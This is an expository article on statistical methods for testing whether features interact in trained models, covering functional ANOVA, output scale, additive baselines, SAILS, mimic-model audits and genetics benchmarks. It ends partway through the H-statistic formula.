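# Testing claims that features interact in a neural network

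## What it means to say that features interact

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which training sets by reducing the network's errors on example data. The network takes a list of input values, called features, and returns an output such as a price, a risk or the probability of a class. Researchers who study trained networks often report that two features interact, meaning that the features matter jointly in a way their separate contributions do not account for. Such a report can be wrong even when every computation is correct. The pattern may come from the units of the output, or from chance in a single training run, and have no counterpart in the patients or genes that supplied the data. Statistical tests guard against some of these errors, but a test needs a precisely defined quantity, and "matter jointly" does not define one.

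### The four-cell contrast

Take a network that scores a patient's risk of bleeding from two drugs, A and B. Write 1 if the patient takes a drug and 0 if not, so that f(1,0) is the score for a patient on drug A alone. With all other features held at fixed values, the network can return only four scores, and one combination of them measures the interaction:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The contrast equals [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)], which is the effect of drug A in patients who take drug B, minus its effect in patients who do not. Suppose the score is 2 with neither drug, 5 with only A and 4 with only B. If the two effects simply add up, the score with both drugs is 7 and the contrast is zero. If the network returns 11 instead, the contrast is 4, because drug A adds 3 points by itself and 7 points on top of drug B. A score of 5 with both drugs gives a contrast of −2, which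 is also an interaction. Swapping the drugs leaves the contrast unchanged, so it cannot show which drug modifies the effect of the other.

In the additive case, both drugs affect the score, and the patient who takes both has the highest score, but the drugs do not interact. People easily mistake this for an interaction. According to Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, many existing methods for ranking feature pairs pick out pairs in which each feature is important by itself, whether or not they interact.

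Chen and colleagues use a definition that does not require the features to be binary. Two features interact in f if f cannot be written as a sum of two functions, one that leaves out the first feature and one that leaves out the second. For positive inputs, x₁ and x₂ interact in the product x₁x₂ but not in log(x₁x₂), which equals log x₁ + log x₂. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026), a method for describing the shape of interactions, gives an equivalent criterion for smooth functions. It differentiates f once with respect to each of the two features, squares the result and averages it over the data. The features interact exactly when that average is above zero.

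When a network has more than two features, the contrast for a pair may be zero at one setting of the remaining features and large at another. The pair is free of interaction only if the contrast is zero for every choice of values, both of the pair and of the remaining features. A single nonzero contrast therefore establishes an interaction, but no finite number of zero contrasts can rule one out.

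### Splitting a function into main effects and interactions

The contrast answers whether two features interact. It does not yet give a way to divide a whole function into the part due to each feature alone and the part due to combinations. Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) does this. For three features it has the form

f(x₁,x₂,x₃) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₁₂(x₁,x₂) + f₁₃(x₁,x₃) + f₂₃(x₂,x₃) + f₁₂₃(x₁,x₂,x₃)

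where f₀ is a constant, the functions of one feature are the main effects, and the rest are interactions of pairs and of the triple.

Without further rules, this decomposition is arbitrary, as Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* with a simple product model. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ seems to have two main effects and an interaction, but it equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which seems to be all interaction. Their other example is AND and OR on binary features. Each is a sum of the same two main effects, a constant, and a multiple of the same centred "exclusive or" pattern, although they look like different kinds of joint effect. The pattern's weight is −0.25 for AND and +0.25 for OR. The four-cell contrast also differs only in sign, at +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

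Centring conditions remove the ambiguity. When the features are statistically independent, the condition is that each component must average to zero over each of its own features. For a table of pairwise interaction values, every row and every column then has mean zero, and anything that a main effect could express has to move into the main effect. Under independence the components also have explicit formulas, in which E denotes an average over the data distribution:

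f₀ = E[f(X)]

f₁(x₁) = E[f(X) | X₁ = x₁] − f₀

f₁₂(x₁,x₂) = E[f(X) | X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂] − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) − f₀

These formulas fail when features are dependent, as real features usually are. Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal variables with correlation ρ, and let f be x₁ + x₂. The average of f is (1 + ρ)x₁ given x₁ and (1 + ρ)x₂ given x₂, so the last formula gives an interaction of −ρ(x₁ + x₂) even though f is additive.

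For dependent inputs, the decomposition can use a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own features. Main effects of different features may then correlate. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the idea from Hoeffding's decomposition for independent inputs (1948) through Stone (1994) to Hooker (2007), who recast it as an optimisation problem for dependent inputs. They assume continuous features on a bounded box and a joint density that stays between two positive constants. Every function with finite variance then has exactly one such decomposition. The density assumption roughly means that every combination of feature values must be possible. If doctors never prescribe drug A without drug B, there are no data on f(1,0), the outcome with A alone,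 and how to split the joint effect becomes a matter of convention.

For two binary features, the interaction component of the decomposition can be calculated from the contrast and the cell probabilities. Hierarchical orthogonality requires the component to equal C/(wS) in the cells (0,0) and (1,1) and −C/(wS) in the other two, where C is the contrast, w is the probability of the cell, and S is the sum of the reciprocals of the four cell probabilities. Ferrere and colleagues report that a similar inverse weighting gives an explicit solution for categorical inputs in general. The interaction contributes a variance of C²/S. With the contrast of 4 from the drug example and four equally common cells, S is 16 and the variance is 1. If 45% of patients take both drugs, 45% take neither and 5% fall in each mixed cell, S rises to about 44 and the variance falls to 0.36, although the network has not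 changed.

So the data distribution affects how much an interaction between two binary features matters, but not whether they interact, provided all four combinations of their values occur. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) makes the more general point that the components of a functional ANOVA decomposition depend on the probability measure in the centring condition. A statement such as "the interaction explains 8% of the variance" therefore has no meaning until its author names the population. The same work notes that a functional ANOVA with only main effects is the generalized additive model, or GAM. This model is the natural baseline against which to test a claimed interaction.

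### The scale of the output

Additivity also depends on the units of the output. A classification network usually computes log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and converts them to a probability p in the last step. Suppose each drug raises the log-odds of bleeding by 1.

| Drugs taken | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0.119 |
| A only | −1 | 0.269 |
| B only | −1 | 0.269 |
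| Both | 0 | 0.500 |
| **Contrast** | **0** | **0.081** |

The drugs do not interact on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, drug A adds 0.150 for a patient without drug B and 0.231 for a patient with drug B, so the contrast is 0.081. Both columns describe the same network, so a claim that features interact is incomplete unless it names the scale. An analyst who wants to know how many additional patients will bleed has good reason to use probabilities, while one who wants to know what the network computes before the final conversion would use log-odds.

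Some interactions remain under any such change of units. If drug A raises the output in patients without drug B and lowers it in patients with drug B, no increasing transformation of the output can make the function additive, because in an additive function the effect of A has the same sign everywhere, and an increasing transformation preserves signs. Such a reversal is much stronger evidence of joint dependence than a difference in the size of the effect.

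In ordinary regression, the choice of scale has produced false findings, apparently many of them. In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) simulated outcomes from two uncorrelated predictors, x and z, whose true interaction was zero. They drew 10,000 datasets for each configuration, with 250 to 1,000 observations each, and fitted a linear model with a product term. For yes/no outcomes generated on the log-odds scale, the linear model worked properly when the two outcomes were about equally common. When roughly 88% of the outcomes were "yes", it produced false interactions far too often, and even more often in larger samples. Logistic regression, which works in log-odds, kept false findings at the intended 5% on the same kind of data.

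A series expansion shows where the false term comes from. Let the log-odds be b₀ + b₁x + b₂z, with no product term. The logistic function that turns log-odds u into a probability begins ½ + u/4 − u³/48. Cubing the sum yields, among other terms, 6b₀b₁b₂xz, and dividing by −48 leaves

−(1/8) b₀b₁b₂xz

The linear model fits this term as an interaction. The term vanishes in the balanced case, when b₀ is zero, but higher-order terms remain, so balance reduces the problem without eliminating it. The expansion is accurate only near zero. For the table above, with each drug recoded as −1 or +1, it predicts a contrast of 0.125, which has the right sign but is larger than the true value of 0.081.

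Domingue and colleagues found the same problem with counts, with outcomes that have a floor or ceiling, and with scores whose units are uneven, such as sums of test items. Models suited to counts and to censored data removed it. They had no such remedy for uneven scores, because the analyst does not normally know how the score distorts the underlying quantity. Robust standard errors, a common safeguard in regression, do not help, because the estimate itself is wrong, not just its margin of error. They also cite a real example, a 2020 study by Coleman and colleagues of genetic risk, trauma and major depression, in which the interaction was significant in a linear model but not in a logistic one.

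In the simulations with yes/no outcomes, the interactions are false only as statements about the process that generated the data, which was additive in log-odds. The probabilities really are non-additive, and the product term captures this. With a floor or an uneven test score, the problem is more serious because the non-additivity comes from the measuring instrument. Domingue and colleagues studied regression models, not neural networks, but the same arithmetic applies. An analyst who compares a network's probabilities with an additive model on the probability scale will find interactions even if the network is perfectly additive in its log-odds.

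### One network, a training procedure, or the data source

Even after the definition and scale are settled, a claim that features interact can be about any of three functions (its possible targets of inference).

"In this network, drug A raises the log-odds of bleeding more when drug B is present" is a claim about one trained network. An analyst with access to the network can test it by feeding in the four combinations of the two drugs and computing the contrast, without recruiting patients or observing outcomes. If the claim concerns an average over many patients, using a finite sample of inputs introduces some error, which the analyst can reduce by evaluating more inputs. Heiß and colleagues run significance tests on quantities computed from a fitted model, but they treat the resulting values as a heuristic, partly because the model's output contains none of the random noise that the usual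 theory assumes. A flexible network will almost never have a contrast of exactly zero, so measuring the size of the interaction is usually more informative than testing whether it exists.

A researcher might instead write that networks of this design, trained on samples of this size from this hospital, tend to learn an interaction between A and B. This claim is about a training procedure, so probing a single network, however thoroughly, cannot support it. The researcher would have to train the network repeatedly, on new or resampled data and with new random starting values, and measure the interaction in each resulting network. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why with random forests, another kind of flexible model, each trained on 100 data points in which one feature has no effect on the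 outcome. The estimated effect of that feature varies from one refit to the next, and a single fit does not show this variation. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) therefore averages an explanation over many fits and estimates its uncertainty from the spread between them.

The third kind of sentence describes the data source and doesn't mention the network, as in "Among patients at this hospital, drug A raises the odds of bleeding more in those who also take drug B." The function in question is E[Y | X], the average outcome Y among patients with given features X. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025) applies the functional ANOVA to this function. We can't query this function as we can a network, so the claim needs observed outcomes, preferably ones not used in training, and a reason to think that the model or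 test approximates the true function closely enough.

The gap between procedure and data source has a simple form. Let Ψ stand for any summary of a function, such as its average contrast. Golchian and Wright split the expected squared error of Ψ, computed on a trained model, into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

The average is over the models that the procedure might produce. Variance is the scatter between refits, and bias is the distance from their average to the true value. Molnar, Freiesleben and König developed this view for two common explanation methods, and Golchian and Wright cite their result that analysing a single fixed model understates the uncertainty about the data source. Refitting exposes the variance but not the bias. For example, the linear model in the simulations of Domingue and colleagues estimates much the same non-existent interaction from one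 dataset after another, so an interval based on refits would be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

Molnar and colleagues also give a case in which the network-level and data-level answers differ completely, again using a tree-based model in place of a network. They trained it to predict a target from 20 features unrelated to that target, and it overfitted. A measure of which features drive the model's predictions showed that it used them, while a measure based on prediction error in new data showed that none were relevant. Both results were correct, because the first measure describes the model and the second describes the data source. In the same way, a model can contain an interaction that is absent from the data source. Even a well-supported interaction in the data source shows only an association. If doctors give drug B mainly to frail patients, for example, the contrast may reflect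 frailty.

### Terms for testing

A test starts from a null hypothesis, here usually that the interaction is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If the test is valid, an analyst who declares an interaction whenever the p-value is at or below 0.05 will do so in at most 5% of cases where none exists. This mistake is called a Type I error. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. It shows both the size of an interaction and the uncertainty about it.

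"Repetitions" means something different for each target. For a single network it means drawing new inputs, for a training procedure it means training again, and for the data source it means collecting new data. An interaction can have a p-value of 0.001 when tested on new inputs to one network and still disappear at the next training run.

Testing many pairs of features increases the chance of false positives. Molnar and colleagues calculate that if 50 unimportant features are each tested at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.923. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, so testing every pair for an interaction creates far more opportunities for false positives than testing each feature for importance. The Bonferroni correction controls the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive (Type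 I error) across all the tests, by dividing the permitted error by the number of tests. For 1,225 pairs, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00004, and many real interactions will fail to meet it.

Researchers who want a list of candidates for further study often accept a looser standard, the false discovery rate (FDR). Chen and colleagues define it as the expected proportion of reported interactions that are false. Controlling the FDR at 0.1 keeps this proportion at or below 10% on average over repetitions of the whole analysis, so any one list of 40 pairs may contain more or fewer than four false interactions.

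## Fitting an additive model as the baseline

A GAM predicts with a sum of curves, one for each feature:

g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d)

An additive model fits one curve per feature and adds them up. Each curve can be nonlinear, but one feature cannot change the effect of another on the sum. Classical generalized additive models (GAMs) build each curve from splines, which are short pieces of polynomial joined smoothly, and some newer versions use ensembles of small decision trees. For a yes/no outcome, the sum usually gives the log-odds.

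An analyst can fit a GAM to the network's outputs or to the labels (the observed outcomes). A GAM fitted to the outputs is a surrogate that describes the network. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, with the network as teacher and the simpler model as student, and they judge the student by its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the network's. A GAM fitted to the labels is an independent alternative to the network and is judged by its accuracy on new data.

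The two fits differ in the most variance they can explain. Labels contain noise that no model can predict. In simulations by Heiß and colleagues, the noise had a fifth of the variance of the true function, so even the true function could explain only 5/6 (about 83%) of the variance in the labels. A network's outputs normally contain no such noise, so a surrogate could explain 100% of their variance, and any shortfall comes from the surrogate's form, the features available to it, or the way the analyst fitted it.

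### Measuring the additive gap

For a surrogate, the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the output scale, run the network on a sample of inputs, and set some of them aside.
2. Fit the GAM to the network's outputs on the remaining inputs, and use cross-validation to decide how freely the curves may bend.
3. On the inputs set aside, compute R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)², where f is the network and f̄ is its average output. The additive gap is 1 − R².
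4. Add pairwise terms hᵢⱼ(xᵢ,xⱼ), refit, and compute R² again on the same held-out inputs.

The rise in R² between the last two steps estimates how much of the variation in the network's output can be explained only by including pairs of features. To compare the GAM with the network as a predictor, the analyst fits the GAM to the labels and measures both models' accuracy on the same held-out cases. The analyst can also use an additive fit to generate artificial data without interactions, which is one way to build a null distribution. If the analyst uses the data to choose which curves enter the GAM, later tests have to account for that choice.

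Besides pairwise interactions, the additive gap may contain interactions among three or more features and the effects of features that the network uses but the analyst left out. Curves that are too stiff also add to the gap, and they can produce a convincing false interaction. Suppose the network computes x₁², and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with correlation ρ = 0.9. A baseline made of straight lines explains none of the variance. Adding the product x₁x₂ raises R² to 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²), or about 90%, because x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁. An analyst who used only straight lines would therefore report a large interaction in a function that has none. The remedy is to make the curves more flexible until the held-out fit stops improving, before adding pairwise terms.

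Correlation between inputs can also hide an interaction. We first consider f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs. The three terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The average of x₁x₂ at any fixed x₁ is zero, so no function of x₁ alone can explain any of its variance, and the same holds for x₂. The best additive fit is therefore x₁ + x₂, with R² = 2/3, and the remaining third of the variance is all due to the interaction.

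With correlation ρ, the product has variance 1 + ρ², and its average at a fixed x₁ is ρx₁², which a curve can follow. The best additive approximation to the product is

ρ + [ρ/(1 + ρ²)](x₁² − 1) + [ρ/(1 + ρ²)](x₂² − 1)

and the variance it leaves unexplained is (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²). At ρ = 0.9 that is 0.020 out of 1.81, so additive curves absorb about 99% of the product term. For the whole function, whose variance is 5.61, the additive fit reaches R² = 0.996.

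A good additive fit on correlated features does not exclude an interaction, as the identity x₁x₂ = ½(x₁² + x₂²) − ½(x₁ − x₂)² shows. When two features almost always move together, the last term stays small, so the product is nearly equal to ½(x₁² + x₂²), which is additive. Yet the four-cell contrast between the values 0 and 1 equals 1 at every correlation. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the product is −1 while the additive fit gives 0.9, but fewer than one input in 100,000 has values that far apart, so the error barely affects R². To look for an interaction, the analyst has to compute contrasts at unusual combinations of values, where the network probably had little training data and its behaviour may not matter to anyone.

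### Mimic models and outcome models

An early audit used both kinds of fit side by side. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, studied risk scores that they could not query, including COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They had only a table of people with their features, their scores and what later happened to them. From it they trained a "mimic model" to predict the score and an "outcome model" to predict the actual outcome. Both had the same form, a GAM with optional pairwise terms:

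h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ,xⱼ)

Because both models are sums, the analyst can subtract one curve from the other to see where the score assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support. The subtraction makes sense only if both targets are on the same scale. Two of the four scores were not linearly related to the log-odds of the outcome, so Tan and colleagues first transformed those scores to make the relation linear.

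The method was checked on scores whose construction was partly known. One was a published rule for predicting weapon possession in police stops, which adds 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. Another was a Chicago police score. The police had released 16 features and stated that the score used eight of them. The mimic model's curves for the other eight were flat.

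To separate real differences from sampling error, Tan and colleagues split the data at two levels. Each of K outer splits set aside a test set, and L inner splits divided the rest into training and validation data, so they trained each model KL times. At a given feature value, they averaged the curve over the inner splits and took the variance of the K averages. The interval for a difference between the two curves is the mean difference plus or minus

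1.96 √[Var(mimic) + Var(outcome) − 2 Cov(mimic, outcome)]

Tan and colleagues describe this variance estimate as conservative. The intervals are pointwise, so the 95% applies to the effect at a single age, such as 50, and not to the whole age curve. A reader who scans the curve for places where the models disagree is in effect running many tests. The resampling retrains only the two transparent models, so the intervals cannot show whether a retrained COMPAS would behave the same way.

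For COMPAS, the two models showed similar effects for the number of prior offences but different effects for ages 18 and 19. The mimic model gave people of those ages low risk, although their outcomes showed no such dip. Tan and colleagues found strong interactions between very young age and other features, such as gender and the degree of the charge. They suggest that a score that handles interactions badly might compensate by lowering the whole age curve at that end. If so, an interaction missing from a model has distorted a main effect.

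Tan and colleagues also compared one interaction directly. In loans from the online lender Lending Club, a home mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008 than afterwards. This interaction reached 0.2 in the outcome model and was much smaller in the mimic model, perhaps because the lender updated its score slowly after the housing crisis. They drew intervals only for single-feature curves, so this comparison has no stated margin of error.

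The fidelity results show how much the makeup of an additive gap can vary. The table gives each type of mimic model's typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting the score. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can represent interactions of any order.

| Score and its range | Straight lines | GAM | GAM with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
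| Lending Club (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |

For Lending Club, the random forest reduces the linear model's error by 0.79, and a GAM, which adds curves but no interactions, already reduces it by 0.67. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore attribute to interactions an improvement that comes mostly from curvature. For the Chicago score, adding pairwise interactions helps a little, and the forest helps much more. The score may contain higher-order interactions, or the GAM may have fitted some shapes badly, and the errors alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

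The error in predicting COMPAS scores stayed near 2 points on a ten-point scale whichever model Tan and colleagues used, so pairwise interactions are unlikely to explain it. Adding about 3,000 more people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. The researchers suspected missing features and devised a test for them. If the score relied on a feature that is missing from the data and also predicts the outcome, the mimic model, which predicts the score, and the model that predicts the outcome should tend to be wrong about the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors had a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and was close to zero for the other scores.

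### SAILS: one additive model per interval

A surrogate for the whole network must fit the network's main effects before it can reveal interactions. SAILS, a method from Heiß and colleagues, avoids this by fitting generalized additive models (GAMs) to the network's local effects, which are the changes in its output when one feature changes slightly.

The analyst picks a feature of interest, xⱼ, and divides its range into intervals. For each observation in an interval from a to b, the analyst runs the model twice, with xⱼ set to a and then to b and everything else unchanged, and computes

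[f(b, other features) − f(a, other features)] / (b − a)

If xⱼ does not interact with any other feature, this slope is the same for every observation in the interval. Heiß and colleagues give the example x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂. Its slope in x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂, so at a fixed x₁ the slope varies only with x₂, because of the interaction term.

SAILS then fits one GAM per interval, with the slope as its target and the remaining features as its inputs. The constant absorbs the main effect of xⱼ, and the curve for another feature xₗ shows how xₗ changes the effect of xⱼ. A flat curve means no pairwise interaction. Heiß and colleagues conjecture that the curves can be read this way, and they support the conjecture with simulations but do not prove it.

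An F-test checks each curve for flatness. It compares the squared error of the GAM without the curve (RSS₀) and with it (RSS₁):

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/q] / [RSS₁/(n − m)]

where q is the number of coefficients in the curve, m the number in the whole GAM, and n the number of observations in the interval. A large F gives a small p-value. Each feature then has one p-value per interval, and SAILS combines the K values by their harmonic mean, K/(1/p₁ + … + 1/p_K). Small values dominate this mean. With 19 intervals, a single p-value of 0.001 and eighteen of 0.5 combine to about 0.018. The harmonic mean tolerates dependence between the tests, which matters because an interaction in one interval usually extends into the next. Finally, SAILS applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard procedure for controlling the false discovery rate across features, and flags every feature whose value is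 below 0.05.

Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS with nine features, of which five interacted with x₁, one through a plain product and the others through exponential, squared, logarithmic and sine terms. Three features had no effect on the outcome. In each of 30 repetitions, they drew 1,000 observations and applied SAILS to the true function, so they knew which interactions existed. With independent features, SAILS found all five interactions and produced very few false positives. It also worked with correlated features, and correctly found no interaction between x₁ and a feature whose correlation with x₁ was about 0.85. Adding complicated three-way interactions weakened the evidence for some real pairwise interactions and slightly increased the number of false positives.

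The method can also sort interactions by shape. If the effect of xⱼ is a straight line whose slope depends on xₗ, the fitted curve for xₗ is the same in every interval. If the interaction is a product of two curves, the fitted curve changes only in scale from one interval to the next. With independent features and no higher-order terms, the method sorted every interaction correctly. It was less reliable with correlated features, particularly for products of curves.

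Results for trained models are harder to judge, and Heiß and colleagues did not test a neural network. For a support vector machine, a model that predicts from the similarity between data points, SAILS often reported interactions with all the other features, including the three irrelevant ones. These may not be errors, because the model's similarity measure combines all features at once. The fitted function therefore probably has small interactions with irrelevant features, even though the data source does not.

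### P-values for a function without noise

Heiß and colleagues treat their p-values as heuristic partly because of the missing noise. Their other reasons are the smoothing penalty on the curves and their use of the harmonic mean as if it were itself a p-value. The missing noise is the most basic problem because it changes what the denominator of F measures.

In ordinary regression, that denominator, RSS₁/(n − m), estimates the variance of the noise. Here it reflects only how badly the GAM fits the slopes. As the GAM gets better, the denominator approaches zero, and F grows without limit for any interaction, however small. Running the model on more inputs also increases F, because RSS₀ − RSS₁ grows roughly in proportion to n while the denominator stays roughly constant. An analyst can therefore make the p-value of a trivial interaction as small as desired by adding inputs.

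In an application from the same work, Heiß and colleagues trained XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, to predict hourly electricity use in the Moroccan city of Tetouan. They examined how the effect of solar radiation depends on six other features. All six came out as interacting with it, and such values ranged from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ down to 2 × 10⁻²⁵⁰. The fitted curves are more useful than these numbers, which do not measure the strength of evidence in any usual sense. For example, the curves show that low radiation went with higher consumption during the day, which is consistent with the need for electric light under an overcast sky.

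The test still means something because the inputs are a random sample. If a feature does not interact with the others and is independent of them, the GAM's misfit is unrelated to it, and the feature's curve picks up only chance patterns, much as it would with real noise. This probably explains the low rate of false alarms in the simulations. False alarms become more likely when the GAM misses a higher-order interaction and features are correlated, because the misfit can then correlate with a feature that does not interact.

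For this reason Heiß and colleagues recommend checking how well the GAMs fit, but the check they used is weak. In the simulations, each interval held about 53 observations, and each GAM had 56 coefficients, seven for each of its eight curves. With so many coefficients, each GAM was almost guaranteed to fit its own training observations nearly perfectly. The reported R² was 1.000 even when the function contained three-way interactions that these GAMs cannot represent. Heiß and colleagues acknowledge that such scores cannot detect overfitting. Scoring the GAMs on held-out inputs could detect it.

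### When the additive baseline matches the network

Genetics has supplied the clearest cases of additive baselines matching or beating deep networks. Experimenters can activate gene A, gene B, both or neither in a cell and measure how strongly thousands of other genes respond, which fills all four cells of the contrast. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used data on 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained seven deep-learning models on all the single activations and half of the pairs, and asked for predictions of the other half. Five of the seven were foundation models, large networks that their developers had already trained on general cell data. The additive baseline predicted

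y(A) + y(B) − y(neither)

where each y is an average on a logarithmic scale. The observed value minus this prediction is exactly the four-cell contrast. The baseline used no data on pairs, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error.

The additive baseline outperformed the models even though the data contained interactions. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared observed and additive values for 1,000 responding genes under each of the 124 pairs, and identified 5,035 interactions among the 124,000 values at a false discovery rate of 5%. They counted a model as predicting an interaction wherever its output differed from the additive value by more than a threshold. No model identified the real interactions better than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells.

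That "no change" baseline predicts interactions only by accident. When two genes each have a strong effect, the additive value is large, so a prediction of zero departs from it. Several deep models behaved the same way. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues often found the same two haemoglobin genes among the top predicted interactions. They traced this to models that predicted almost no response when both genes were active, although each gene has a strong effect alone. A network's output can therefore depart from additivity because the network has failed to learn the main effects.

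Other groups reported similar failures for related tasks. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found that another simple method outperformed deep models. *Diversity by Design* (2025) examines why the plain average of all treated cells scores so well. The preprint *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes such results to the scoring, because common measures such as mean squared error often fail to separate good predictions from poor ones. It reports that with better-calibrated measures, across 14 datasets, deep models beat the average and linear baselines, and "in some cases" the additive baseline for pairs. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* treats the question as open.

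A larger comparison has since supported parts of both positions. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures. When the training data included one or both genes of a pair, additive and linear baselines often outperformed the complex models. But the rankings changed with the measure, and one deep model, PerturbNet, was clearly best at identifying which genes respond. Li and colleagues recommend that future models directly target the part of the response that the additive prediction doesn't explain. Only that part is relevant to a claim about interactions, and a good score on the full response is little evidence that a model predicts it well.

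Beating the additive baseline does not prove that a network has learned an interaction. The sum above contains the measurement errors of three separate averages, so a perfectly additive model could beat it by estimating the single effects more precisely. A fairer baseline is an additive model fitted to the same training data as the network, including the pairs. Some simple baselines are not additive. For a pair of genes, *Systema* uses the average of the two single-gene profiles, which equals the untreated level plus half the sum of the two effects. An additive model would beat that baseline wherever effects simply add up, so beating it is not evidence of an interaction.

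Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* trains networks on roughly 100 to 200 protein variants, mainly pairs of beneficial mutations, and predicts which combinations of five to seven mutations will work best. Its developers attribute the results, which include an enzyme up to 256 times as active as the natural one, to learned interactions between mutations. DeWitt Lab's *Additivity is all you need?* (2026) tests that explanation with the developers' own code and data. It fits a linear model without interactions to the same training data. For variants with five to nine mutations, the linear model's predictions had a correlation above 0.999 with the network's. The network was no more accurate than the linear model on held-out data.

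The developers also cited results from public datasets, where predictions improved when they added double mutants to the training data, and improved again with triple mutants. But larger training sets help an additive model too, since every double mutant provides another measurement of the effects of two single mutations. DeWitt Lab fitted an additive model to the same datasets and found the same trend.

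On this evidence the claim about the networks fails, although the improved proteins are real. The mutations may still interact in the proteins themselves. A reviewer of the critics' preprint, *Additive baselines furnish no evidence for epistasis learning by MULTI-evolve*, points out that the developers measured each combination only once, so nobody can tell an interaction from measurement error. Too little data can also keep a network from learning interactions that exist. Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025) simulated inherited traits and found that deep learning outperformed linear models only when the number of samples was at least 20% of the number of possible interactions.

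### Describing the network or replacing it

If a simple model predicts as well as a network, there may be no reason to explain the network. Cynthia Rudin made this case in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a surrogate that matched a network everywhere would make the network unnecessary, and that any other surrogate is wrong about some inputs, so its user cannot fully trust it about any particular person. She also disputed the common belief that simple models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age or number of arrests.

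Tan and colleagues measured how often each outcome model ranks a person who had the outcome above one who did not, and their results support her on the second point. For reoffending, a linear model got 73% of these comparisons right, a GAM 74%, a GAM with pairwise interactions 75% and a random forest 73%. The forest beat the GAMs only for weapon possession in police stops, by 87% to 85%.

But we cannot use a simple model trained on labels to answer questions about the network. In the Chicago police data, for example, the outcome model assigned importance to the eight features that the police say their score ignores, including race and sex. An auditor who treated that model as a description of the score would have accused the police of using those features, although the police's account and the mimic model both indicate that they did not. Auditors, defendants and regulators usually cannot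 replace a vendor's model, so they have to describe the one in use.

In their simulations, Heiß and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy had learned interactions of visibly different shapes. A GAM with pairwise terms that matches a network's accuracy may therefore contain an interaction that the network lacks, or lack one that the network has.

Rudin's objection to surrogates is strongest when someone uses one to justify a decision about an individual. Testing a claim that two features interact in a network depends less on the surrogate, because the analyst can use it to find a candidate pair and then compute the contrast on the network itself. For a claim about patients or genes, her advice is sound wherever the features are meaningful. The analyst can fit the GAM to the labels with and without the pair and compare the two fits on new data, without using a network. Her advice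 is harder to apply to images or text, where a curve for a single pixel or word explains little, and surrogates for language models need other kinds of features.

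## Scoring an interaction and finding its null distribution

An additive fit shows how much of a network's output depends on interactions in total. To find out which features interact, an analyst computes an interaction score for each pair. This score is rarely zero, even when the training data contained no interactions, so the analyst also has to find its null distribution, which is the distribution of scores in that case.

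### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, built their score from partial dependence. To compute the partial dependence of a model on feature j at a value xⱼ, the analyst sets the feature to xⱼ in all N rows of the data, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the outputs. Setting two features at once gives the joint partial dependence. After shifting each function so that it averages zero over the data, the analyst computes

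H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [F̂ⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ,xᵢₖ) − F̂ⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − F̂ₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ F̂ⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ,xᵢₖ)²

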